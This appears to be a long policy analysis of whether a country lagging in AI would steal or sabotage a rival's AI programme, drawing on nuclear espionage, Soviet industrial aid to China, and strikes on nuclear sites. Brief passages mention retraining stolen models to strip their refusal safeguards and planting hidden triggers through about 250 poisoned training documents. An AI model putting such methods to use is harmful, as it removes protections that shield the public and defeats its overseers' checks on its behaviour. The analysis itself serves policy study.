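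Britain's bomb project took five years, a year longer than the Soviet one, even though more than 20 members of its wartime mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory when they came home. In 1944 planners expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone. The returning scientists could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. The blocks of explosive also shrank unevenly as they cooled, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

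The British result fits poorly with the theory that moving people is what counts, since Britain had the people but did no better than a country that had only the documents. This was partly because Britain was poorer and other government bodies would not release skilled staff. The 20 scientists also brought home only part of the skill, because they had not done every job at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the five countries known to have tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs.

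| Country | Bomb project began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | 3 |

Every later country to build an atomic bomb took longer than the United States, even though it knew from the start that the bomb was possible. However, each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so the dates do not show how long the design alone took.

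Three of the four later countries then moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi think tacit knowledge may matter less for the second step. Another possible reason is that building the first bomb trains the people who will build the next.

### What the Soviet advisers left behind in China

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but it broke the promise and withdrew its experts in 1960. Chinese colleagues remembered two of them, both nuclear weapons designers, as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The two left behind shredded papers that still contained useful data on implosion. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

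The Soviet Union had already supplied China with a reactor and design data for a uranium separation plant, and had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. Several hundred thousand people worked on the Chinese bomb project, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned the basics of finding and refining uranium. The Chinese built a uranium implosion bomb instead of copying the plutonium type that the Soviet Union, Britain and France had started with. They solved the usual problems with shaping explosives and with bubbles in metal castings without foreign designers. Their success suggests that a large body of trained engineers can make up for having no contact with the people who designed the original.

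The withdrawal of Soviet experts also interrupted a large programme of industrial aid to China. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses this interruption to separate the value of equipment from the value of training. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of its own factories in China, including 304 steel plants. Each plant was to receive modern Soviet machinery, and then Soviet experts who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Fires, floods, railway accidents and a shortage of interpreters delayed the deliveries. When the aid stopped in July 1960, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and were running on old Chinese equipment.

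Three of the plants were meant to have the same blast furnace, copied from one in Volgograd. Baotou received the furnace and the experts. Tangshan received the furnace but not the experts, who had to go home before they could get there. Taiyuan received neither, because a fire destroyed its furnace before delivery. A foreign specialist who visited in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking", and much of the output was scrap.

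Giorcelli and Li follow all 304 plants for four decades. In simplified form, their equation for each plant in each year is

ln(output) = plant effect + year effect + β × (received machinery) + γ × (also received training)

The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, and the year effect removes changes that affected them all. β measures what the machinery added compared with no Soviet help, and γ measures what training added on top of the machinery. Giorcelli and Li estimate both for each year before and after the help arrived, which shows how the effects grew or faded.

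For the first two years, the output of plants that received only machinery did not differ significantly from that of plants with no Soviet help. By the seventh year they were producing 12 per cent more, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machinery-only plants within two years, 19.1 per cent more within 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40.

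The trained plants kept improving because their staff could run the furnaces better and could also replace them with newer ones. Soviet experts had taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two. By the late 1960s the Soviet machinery was obsolete, and the trained plants were much more likely to install the newer furnaces that replaced it. They also developed a modern steelmaking process themselves while China was almost cut off from foreign technology.

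These results depend on the delays being accidental. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups of plants had similar output, staff and equipment before the help arrived, and that the government did not favour one group afterwards. Chinese statistics from the period are often unreliable, but the study uses internal reports of steel output in tons, which is harder to fake than output by value. Giorcelli and Li also found a similar pattern in the other industries that the Soviet Union had helped, though with data for fewer years.

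A successful thief is most like a plant that received machinery without training, except that spies rarely deliver a working factory. Those plants' gains of up to 12 per cent lasted long enough to matter in a short contest. But the gains faded as the machinery aged, and the plants were no more likely to replace it than plants that had received no help. A laggard in AI would face the same problem within months.

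### China's fighters and their engines

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder because weapons have become so much more complex. In 1906 Britain launched the Dreadnought, which made all earlier battleships outdated, and within about three years Germany had a comparable ship in service. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighters after years of spying. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes the Gillis on Chinese hackers who broke in to steal American secrets in 2007, 2009 and 2011. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22.

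The engine was one of the hardest parts to copy. The turbine blades of a jet engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with fine cooling channels inside. A stolen drawing can show the shape of the blade and a sample can reveal the alloy, but neither shows how to produce thousands of good blades in a row. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis note that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They also describe engine problems in the J-15, an older Chinese fighter. China had bought Russian engines for years and could take them apart, yet early J-20s still used Russian engines.

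Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in a 2019 *Correspondence* in the same journal. China has since made progress that counts against pessimism about its chances. In 2023 it fitted its WS-15 engine to the J-20, which The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'* calls a significant milestone. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight, three months before the United States chose a company to build its own next fighter.

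The F-22 flew with engines of a similar class in 1997, 26 years before the J-20 did. China eventually acquired much of the skill, but it took decades of spending and practice, so the Gillis were right that stealing designs would not produce it quickly. For a state deciding whether to attack a rival, how soon the thief gains the skill matters more than whether it eventually does.

### Pakistan's stolen centrifuges and Libya's bought ones

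In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm connected to URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He went home with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, and took charge of Pakistan's enrichment plant. Although Pakistan also had engineers who could work with him, it still needed about ten years to produce uranium pure enough for a bomb.

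Pakistan may also have received a complete bomb design from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, according to press reports that Dennis cites. Dennis thinks the gift had little effect on how quickly Pakistan built its own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a report that the Pakistanis took several years to master implosion despite working from a proven design.

Khan later sold the same technology to Libya, which had plenty of money but few people with the skill to use what it bought. From 1997 Libya bought centrifuges, parts and a bomb design. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium, and it told international inspectors that it had nobody competent to assess the bomb design. Foreign pressure and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts cut the programme short, so Libya might have got further with more time. But Dennis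 points out that even with a complete set of equipment, Libya would have depended on Khan for the skill to use it.

Iraq had far more scientists than Libya and also tried to buy its way past the difficult parts, acquiring vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed measuring equipment and relevant computer programs. By 1991, after about 15 years, it still had no bomb. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a slower route, but one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote calls the lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel".

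### What makes absorption succeed

The thieves and copiers that succeeded had their own engineers, who could redo much of the work. Not all of these engineers needed experience with the stolen technology, because related fields could teach them part of the skill. Khariton had studied explosions during the war, and civilian nuclear power has taught engineers in several countries to handle dangerous metals. The thieves and copiers also needed an industry that could make parts to the required standard, and the Soviet Union had to build much of that industry during its bomb project.

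A thief can try to move the experts as well as the documents. According to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers about detonators. Spies who flee to the country they worked for could in principle teach its engineers too, but *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* notes that distrust limited the usefulness of George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two spies whom the Soviet Union brought home from the American bomb project. Ordinary hiring, study abroad and the return of emigrants attract less suspicion and can bring in more people.

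Stolen technology may go out of date while the thief is still learning to use it. As a rough illustration, if a technology stays useful for T months and the thief needs t months to absorb it, the thief can use it for at most a share 1 − t/T of its useful life. The Soviet steel machinery was modern for about 15 years and the training took three, which leaves four-fifths. If an AI method stayed useful for only six months, a thief that needed three months to absorb it could use it for at most half that time, and one that needed a year would get no use from it. AI may be easier to absorb if a stolen model can supply some of the missing skill.

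Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. In the simple model of the laggard's choice, such a delay lowers *a*, the share of the danger that theft removes, and the drop is largest for a technology that improves every few months.

Governments can misjudge how hard it will be to put stolen technology to use, just as many physicists misjudged how hard it would be to design the atomic bomb. An intelligence service that counts the files it has stolen may be especially confident, and its government might hold back from sabotage because of thefts that its engineers cannot use. That restraint could end suddenly when the engineers report that they are falling behind.

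An attack would also put the movement of people at risk. A hacker may be able to steal documents from a hostile country, but students, returning emigrants and foreign specialists can move only while governments let them. F, the value of what an attack would cut off, would therefore be larger for a laggard that expected to learn mainly from people than for one that relied on stolen files.

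## What a thief would gain from an AI lab today

How much a laggard could do with stolen American AI depends partly on what it took. A lab's weights, algorithmic insights and staff know-how differ in how hard they are to steal, how a thief could use them and how soon they go out of date.

### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a trillion of them fill a few terabytes. A company can slow the theft of a file this large by limiting how much data leaves its data centres. Hardly anyone needs the file itself, since even the company's own researchers can do most of their work by sending the model questions. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage concluded that companies could realistically protect the weights of their best models, even if much else leaked.

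He did not think they had managed it yet. Companies were tightening their security as fast as they thought they could, but he expected this to fall short against a sophisticated state. Some companies admitted this, and others were not trying to stop such attackers. Strict security slows research because it lets fewer people work on a model, and no company at the time led its closest competitor by more than a few months.

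A thief can use a stolen model immediately and can also retrain it, for instance to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Banerjee doubts that the thief could make money by selling public access, since the original company has more chips and could serve customers more cheaply. The copy also goes out of date quickly. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their pace, a copy of the best commercially available American model would outperform their own models for about six months. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth more, and Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of one that makes its owner's research five times faster.

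Companies have begun to hold back some of their models, which gives China a new reason to steal them. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, because the two countries had different goals. American companies try to build the most capable system at any cost. Chinese companies offer free models that are cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, which wins users abroad and undercuts American sales. China also blocks American AI services, and by April it had bought none of the advanced chips that the US had recently allowed it to buy. Its government worries that foreign technology could stop working in a crisis or carry hidden instructions.

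By the time Lohn testified, the leading models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had kept its strongest hacking model, Mythos, off the open market. China could not find out what Mythos could do without stealing it. American companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models had found, which made the companies more attractive targets.

Lohn still called China's incentives mixed. Those incentives are a poor guide to whether theft would restrain China from sabotage. A state that steals a model for hacking gets a useful weapon for a few months, but that does little to reassure it about who will lead in AI five years from now.

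### Insights

Some algorithmic insights fit in a few lines of pseudocode or a sentence of conversation, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop said even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

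Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 kinds of attack that could expose a lab's insights. The 20 experts they consulted rated attacks that work through people, including careless employees, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Brundage similarly thought that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much.

In 2024, RAND researchers defined five levels of security for weights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker, and the 2026 report applies the same scale to insights. The first two levels are ordinary good practice, which most leading developers may already follow. The third adds a programme against insider threats and splits the company's network into separate parts. At the fourth and fifth, a lab would have to isolate its researchers in special facilities, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and communication,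 possibly with a government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second.

A thief can use a stolen insight repeatedly, but must still train its own models. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that had stolen the method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, but would have needed its own chips, data and good engineers. Chinese developers have the engineers, so chips are the more likely obstacle for them.

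Some insights stay valuable for weeks and others for years. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months on average. At that rate, a lab that was six months behind in its methods and stole everything it was missing would get about 1.7 times as much out of its chips.

### Know-how

Know-how has always been the slowest thing to steal, and most of it still spreads when the people who have it move. Lohn describes Chinese efforts to recruit AI researchers with rewards, as in the Thousand Talents programme, and with threats. He adds that American policies have helped China by discouraging foreign researchers from staying.

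But companies are now writing down more of what their staff know. AI agents work best with plenty of information, so a firm that wants them to do its work has to record how that work is done. Lohn compares this with the machines that print the most advanced chips. Someone with stolen blueprints would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists only in engineers' heads. As firms reorganise around AI agents, more of this kind of knowledge will be stored in files that a hacker can copy.

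AI labs have probably gone further in this direction than most firms, since they already use agents for much of their own research. A thief might therefore find records of failed experiments and of how engineers rescued failing training runs. These records would probably stay useful longer than any single model, because the same problems recur each time a lab trains a new one.

### The dispute over distillation

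Distillation gives a laggard some of a model's abilities without a break-in. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese developers train on American models' answers and also use those models to clean their data and grade their own models' work. This computing runs on American chips, which frees the developers' own chips for other uses.

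Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, split among three companies. According to CNAS, one outside researcher estimated that they amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A third of that total would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS says the difference is "by orders of magnitude", but it is roughly one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, and the companies collect it quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

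In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than CNAS had. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their AI development, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so data from GPT-5 could only have gone into later versions. This suggests that the agencies compiled the list carelessly, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

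*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) says Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American government is building a case for penalties and the developers want credit for their own research.

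CNAS explains why outsiders can't determine how much distillation helps Chinese models. A clean test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data and the starting model are secret. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well on software and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce that pattern, but so would Chinese companies concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

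CNAS argues that the distillation campaigns must be useful, because competitive firms would not otherwise spend so much on them. This is a fair argument, but firms also spend heavily on things that make only a small difference. American countermeasures reportedly helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, which is better evidence that distillation matters. If other Chinese companies slow down as the blocks tighten, that would support the American official's view over the developers'.

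According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Chinese model on OpenAI's answers in 2024, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American companies can also make distillation less useful by subtly altering their models' answers when they suspect it, as the three agencies advise. According to Lohn, source code that leaked from Anthropic this spring showed that the company was already using such a method against developers copying its product.

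How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters to Beijing's choice between theft and sabotage, because distillation is a form of copying that Beijing can already see working. The more China's progress depends on it, the more reason Beijing has to expect that copying will keep China close, and the more it would lose if the United States cut off its access. China's armed forces also benefit, since military researchers have trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

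### How far China's chips would stretch

Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

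The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of roughly five to one. Chinese companies have also trained models abroad and on smuggled chips.

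Other comparisons give very different ratios because they count different things. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that American data centres of every kind have a little over twice the capacity of Chinese ones (56 gigawatts against 24). Those figures measure electrical power, much of which runs ordinary computing. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. If smuggling and foreign purchases stopped, China would depend much more on Huawei, and the national gap would widen towards that figure. Five to one is the best current estimate, though it is a year old, and Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales in November.

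A fifth of the leader's compute is enough for some uses of a stolen model. If the model takes up two terabytes, one running copy would need at least 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A site with 81,000 H100s could hold about 3,000 copies, enough for a large hacking campaign or for a government's analysts. The thief would still be at a disadvantage in a race to automate research, because the leader could run many more copies and give each one more chips for experiments.

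### When the skill is in the file

In the historical cases, thieves who got a design still had to find or train people with the skill to use it, which often took years. AI might be different, because a model that can do research carries some of that skill in its weights. The Chinese steelworkers at Tangshan had a Soviet furnace but no Soviet experts. A laggard that stole a capable research model would have something closer to the experts, and could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed.

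*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill. It defines "research taste" as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI development, including how to select training data. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single chip and reports back, and the model decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Every model works with the same coding agent, so the scores mostly reflect how well each model chose its experiments.

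Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the same tasks and the same coding agent to 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

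In the best models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A model a few months old is therefore a much worse researcher than the newest one, and a stolen model's research skill goes out of date much faster than stolen training methods do. The table assumes that the recent trend in efficiency continues and that training methods keep improving at the rate measured between 2012 and 2023.

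| Age of the stolen material | Efficiency of training methods, compared with the leader's | Efficiency of the model as a researcher, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% |
| 2 months | 84% | 63% |
| 3 months | 77% | 50% |
| 6 months | 59% | 25% |
| 12 months | 35% | 6% |

The last column is uncertain because the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a range of 9 to 44 per cent at six months.

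The six-month row roughly describes China without theft. With a fifth of the chips, 59 per cent of the training efficiency and 25 per cent of the research efficiency, China's research effort would be about 3 per cent of the American one. If it stole the newest methods and the newest model, it would match the leader's efficiency, and its research effort would rise to 20 per cent, limited only by its chips. The gap would shrink from about 5.1 doublings to 2.3, so theft would remove a little over half of it. With Parrack's figure of a nine-to-one compute gap, theft would remove a little under half.

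If the danger to China is proportional to that gap, a, the share of the danger that successful theft removes, would be about 0.5. That is higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 for the Soviet atomic bomb and far higher than the figure for East German industry. The reduction in danger would last only as long as the thefts continued, because a stolen copy would lose half its relative value as a researcher in three months.

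The multiplication is crude. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly a researcher gets results on one chip, but a country short of chips mostly has to run fewer experiments at once. Their tasks also had a fast, reliable score, which real research rarely has. When they hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

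These models may also lack some of a researcher's skill. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none that used a truly new component, though none of the human experts' submissions did either. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, which the best humans checked for from the start.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and models seem to be weaker there. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, asked them to propose research, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell well short on specific approaches. This kind of judgement is hard to score because researchers often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from experts'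 preferences between proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers only 77 per cent of the time. A laggard with many good scientists, such as China, could choose the problems itself and leave the experiments to the stolen model.

A laggard may be able to get this skill without stealing the file. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, and a Chinese company that got around the restrictions could use it for research. But Anthropic could read the company's questions, refuse some of them or close the account. A laggard would gain much more by stealing a research model that the leader was keeping for its own use.

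### How sure a thief could be

None of the publicly known thefts and leaks from American AI companies, such as Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the leak of Anthropic's source code, included the weights of a leading model.

These cases are weak evidence about whether China has succeeded elsewhere, because a state that had copied a model would have good reason to hide it. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond to a secret phrase, which would let it recognise a stolen copy that the thief offered to the public. A careful thief would use the copy only in private. Chinese hackers also have a long record of success against other well-defended targets. Lohn's examples include the theft of intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009 and the theft of the American government's personnel records.

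The Chinese government knows what its own services have obtained, so it could be much more or less confident of stealing AI technology than outsiders would guess from the public cases. Its own confidence, rather than the outsiders' estimate, affects its decision to attack. But even a government that had already stolen one model could not be sure of stealing the next. Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, because the company would tighten its security once it found out, although he would not be surprised if there were many chances. A single theft is not worth much if, within three months, the copy is only half as good at research as the leader's newest model.

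A thief would also have to decide whether to trust the stolen model. Lohn cites research showing that 250 planted documents in the training data are enough to give a model a hidden trigger. Chinese officials already worry about such triggers in foreign models, and a government that feared them might hesitate to let a stolen model do its most sensitive research.

A state with good spies can be fairly confident of stealing insights, because they can leak in so many ways. An even chance of stealing a continuing supply of the newest weights seems generous. The difference matters in the simple model of the laggard's choice. With L = 100, q = 0.5, C = 20 and a = 0.5, a laggard that was certain of its thefts would gain 25 from an attack, and would hold back if the supply of stolen material that an attack would end (F) was worth more than 10 to it. If its thefts had only an even chance of success,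 it would gain 37.5 from an attack, and would hold back only if F was worth more than 35.

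## Which states have attacked a rival's programme

If expecting to steal a rival's technology reduces the incentive to sabotage it, a laggard with good spies should leave the leader's programme alone, and most attacks should come from states that had little to learn from their targets. Nuclear weapons offer the best test, because several governments have bombed or sabotaged a rival's nuclear sites and others have left records of why they decided not to.

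### The Soviet Union and the American bomb

The Soviet Union in the 1940s is the closest match to China's position today. It was behind the United States in a technology that could decide wars, it had agents inside the main American laboratory, and as far as anyone knows it never damaged an American plant. It had opportunities to do so. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* reports that David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. He could presumably have tampered with such parts too.

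Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, aged 19. His reasoning resembled the calming argument, because he expected theft to restore the balance of power. A former KGB officer later recorded Hall's reasons in notes on the agency's archives. Hall thought that nobody could take the bomb away from the countries developing it, so the Soviet Union had to keep up with their progress to avoid arriving at a peace conference "in the position of a power subjected to blackmail".

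Moscow may not have shared Hall's motive. He was a communist, and he also told his contact that the Soviet Union was the only country fit to have such a weapon. Stalin's government had other reasons to leave the Manhattan Project alone.

The Soviet Union and the United States were allies until 1945, and the Americans had started their bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Soviet sabotage would have endangered the supplies that the United States was sending to the Red Army, and might have helped Hitler. Beria also doubted his spies' reports, and a government has little reason to sabotage a project it suspects is a hoax.

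After Hiroshima, Soviet sabotage could no longer prevent an American bomb. It could still have slowed the growth of the stockpile, which held only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and depended on three plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. But an attack on Hanford might have started a war with the only country that had atomic weapons. Soviet spy networks in North America had also been damaged in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and exposed several agents.

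The expectation of stealing American secrets probably gave Moscow one more reason not to sabotage the American programme. A suspicious accident at an American plant would have set off a hunt for spies, which might have exposed Klaus Fuchs, who kept supplying secrets until 1949. This is F in the simple model of the laggard's choice.

The Soviet government had no objection in principle to attacking nuclear sites. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that in the 1970s it asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. In August 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, it threatened China's nuclear sites, though Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, are unsure whether it meant to carry out the threat. The Soviet Union was far ahead of both countries and had nothing to steal from them, which fits the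 argument that expecting to steal a rival's technology reduces the incentive to sabotage it. But both countries were also much weaker than the United States, so the two cases also fit the explanation that fear of retaliation deters attacks.

Moscow also kept the means of sabotage despite its success at theft. Files that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin copied and took to Britain in 1992 describe plans to disrupt American power supplies in a war.

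The Soviet Union's alliance with the United States before 1945 and American power afterwards are enough to explain why it did not attack the American nuclear programme. Its thefts from the programme may also have discouraged an attack, but no known Soviet document gives them as the reason.

### Attacks on nuclear sites

The political scientist Fuhrmann wrote in about 2012 that states had attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts only three clear cases, in Norway, Iraq and Syria, because she excludes strikes during the Iran–Iraq and Gulf wars. The table includes those strikes and the main attacks since.

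| Year | Attacker | Target | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Heavy water plant in occupied Norway | Feared that Germany was ahead | Months of delay, then the loss of the remaining stock |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osirak reactor | At war, neither side near a bomb | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak | Far ahead | Reactor destroyed |
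| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran's Bushehr power plant | At war, neither side near a bomb | Repeated damage |
| 1991, 1993, 1998 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites | Far ahead | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria's al-Kibar reactor | Far ahead | Heavy damage, site abandoned |
| About 2007–10 | United States and Israel, by most accounts | Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | Far ahead | About 1,000 centrifuges broken |
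| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iranian nuclear sites | Far ahead | Severe damage, length of delay disputed |

The Allied campaign in Norway is the best example of an attack by states that thought they were in a race. Heavy water allows a reactor to make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and the plant at Vemork was Germany's main source of heavy water. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, Norwegian saboteurs blew up its equipment in February 1943, and bombers hit it that November. In 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. Germany had decided against a crash bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies did not know that.

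As Allied armies advanced through Europe, an American mission called Alsos followed close behind, seizing German scientists, papers and uranium. So the Allies attacked the German programme while it was out of reach and seized its assets once they could get to them. In March 1940, before Germany invaded Norway, French agents removed the country's entire stock of heavy water, which supplied French research and deprived Germany of it. A thief who copies a model's weights gains the technology but doesn't deprive the owner of it, because the owner still has the original.

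Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but it probably built its first in the late 1960s, so it did not need Iraqi or Syrian technology. In June 1981 it bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that was under international inspection. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the reactor was meant to train Iraqi scientists, not to produce plutonium for weapons, and that the attack made Iraq far more determined to build a bomb. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because of the political damage it would cause, and Israel bombed the reactor alone.

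Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the closest of these attacks to what a state lagging in AI might do to a rival's lab. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings, and it broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines within months.

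In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists. American bombers then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex at Isfahan. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks set Iran's programme back one to two years, while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Inspectors could also no longer verify the location of Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

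Israel's spies had penetrated the Iranian programme long before that. In 2018 they stole tens of thousands of pages of its records from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel used the records to persuade other governments that Iran had lied about its weapons work, and knowledge of that kind also helps an attacker choose its targets. The case therefore supports the argument that access makes sabotage easier. Israel also attacked despite its excellent access, but this is weaker evidence against the calming argument, because Israel was not behind and was not looking for designs to copy.

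### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The government never adopted the idea. It had few bombs, it feared that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe in response, and many officials thought the American monopoly would last for years.

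Some Americans called for preventive war more openly in 1950, after the Soviet test and Fuchs's confession. In August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war a few days later. The United States had learned that spies had helped to end its nuclear monopoly, and it responded with prosecutions and a bigger weapons programme.

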